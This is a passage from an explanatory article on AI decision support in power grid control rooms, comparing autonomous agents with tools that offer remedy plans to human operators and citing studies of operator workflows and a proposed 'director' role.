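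The tool also has less need to assess its own limits, because the operator can compare its plans and see when none of them removes an overload. Xd_silly's search produced much the same information for the agent, but its alarm couldn't convey it to the operator.

In return, the operator has to spend time on every problem, including those that an agent could have solved alone. When time is short, the operator may also accept the first plan on the list without checking it, and might then be no better informed than if an agent had made the decision.

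How well each arrangement works depends on the time available. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, the operators had time to compare plans, but their forecasts were uncertain. Close to real time, they knew what the problem was but had to act fast. An agent's speed is therefore most useful close to real time, when a person has the least time to take over from it.

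Koster and colleagues propose a compromise for a sudden line outage, in which the software searches quickly for a remedy while the operator stays in charge. The software raises the alarm, and the operator checks the existing plans for losing that line. The operator then tells the software which region to search and gives it less than five minutes to find a remedy that would also withstand the loss of another line. This is only a design so far, and the current version of GridOptions can't take such instructions.

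Mussi and colleagues go further and suggest that the operator should act as a "director", who sets goals for one or more agents and leaves the details to them. A director would do more than wait for an alarm, but wouldn't have to approve every switching action.

Mussi and colleagues point out that railway signalling works independently of the software that reschedules trains, so a bad rescheduling decision can't create a dangerous situation. Grids have no equally complete safeguard, because the equipment that protects an overloaded line can also spread the failure. A grid company that lets an agent act alone therefore depends more on a person being able to step in, and no one has yet run trials to show how often that would work. For now, it is safer to introduce AI into a grid control room by having it offer options to the operator.
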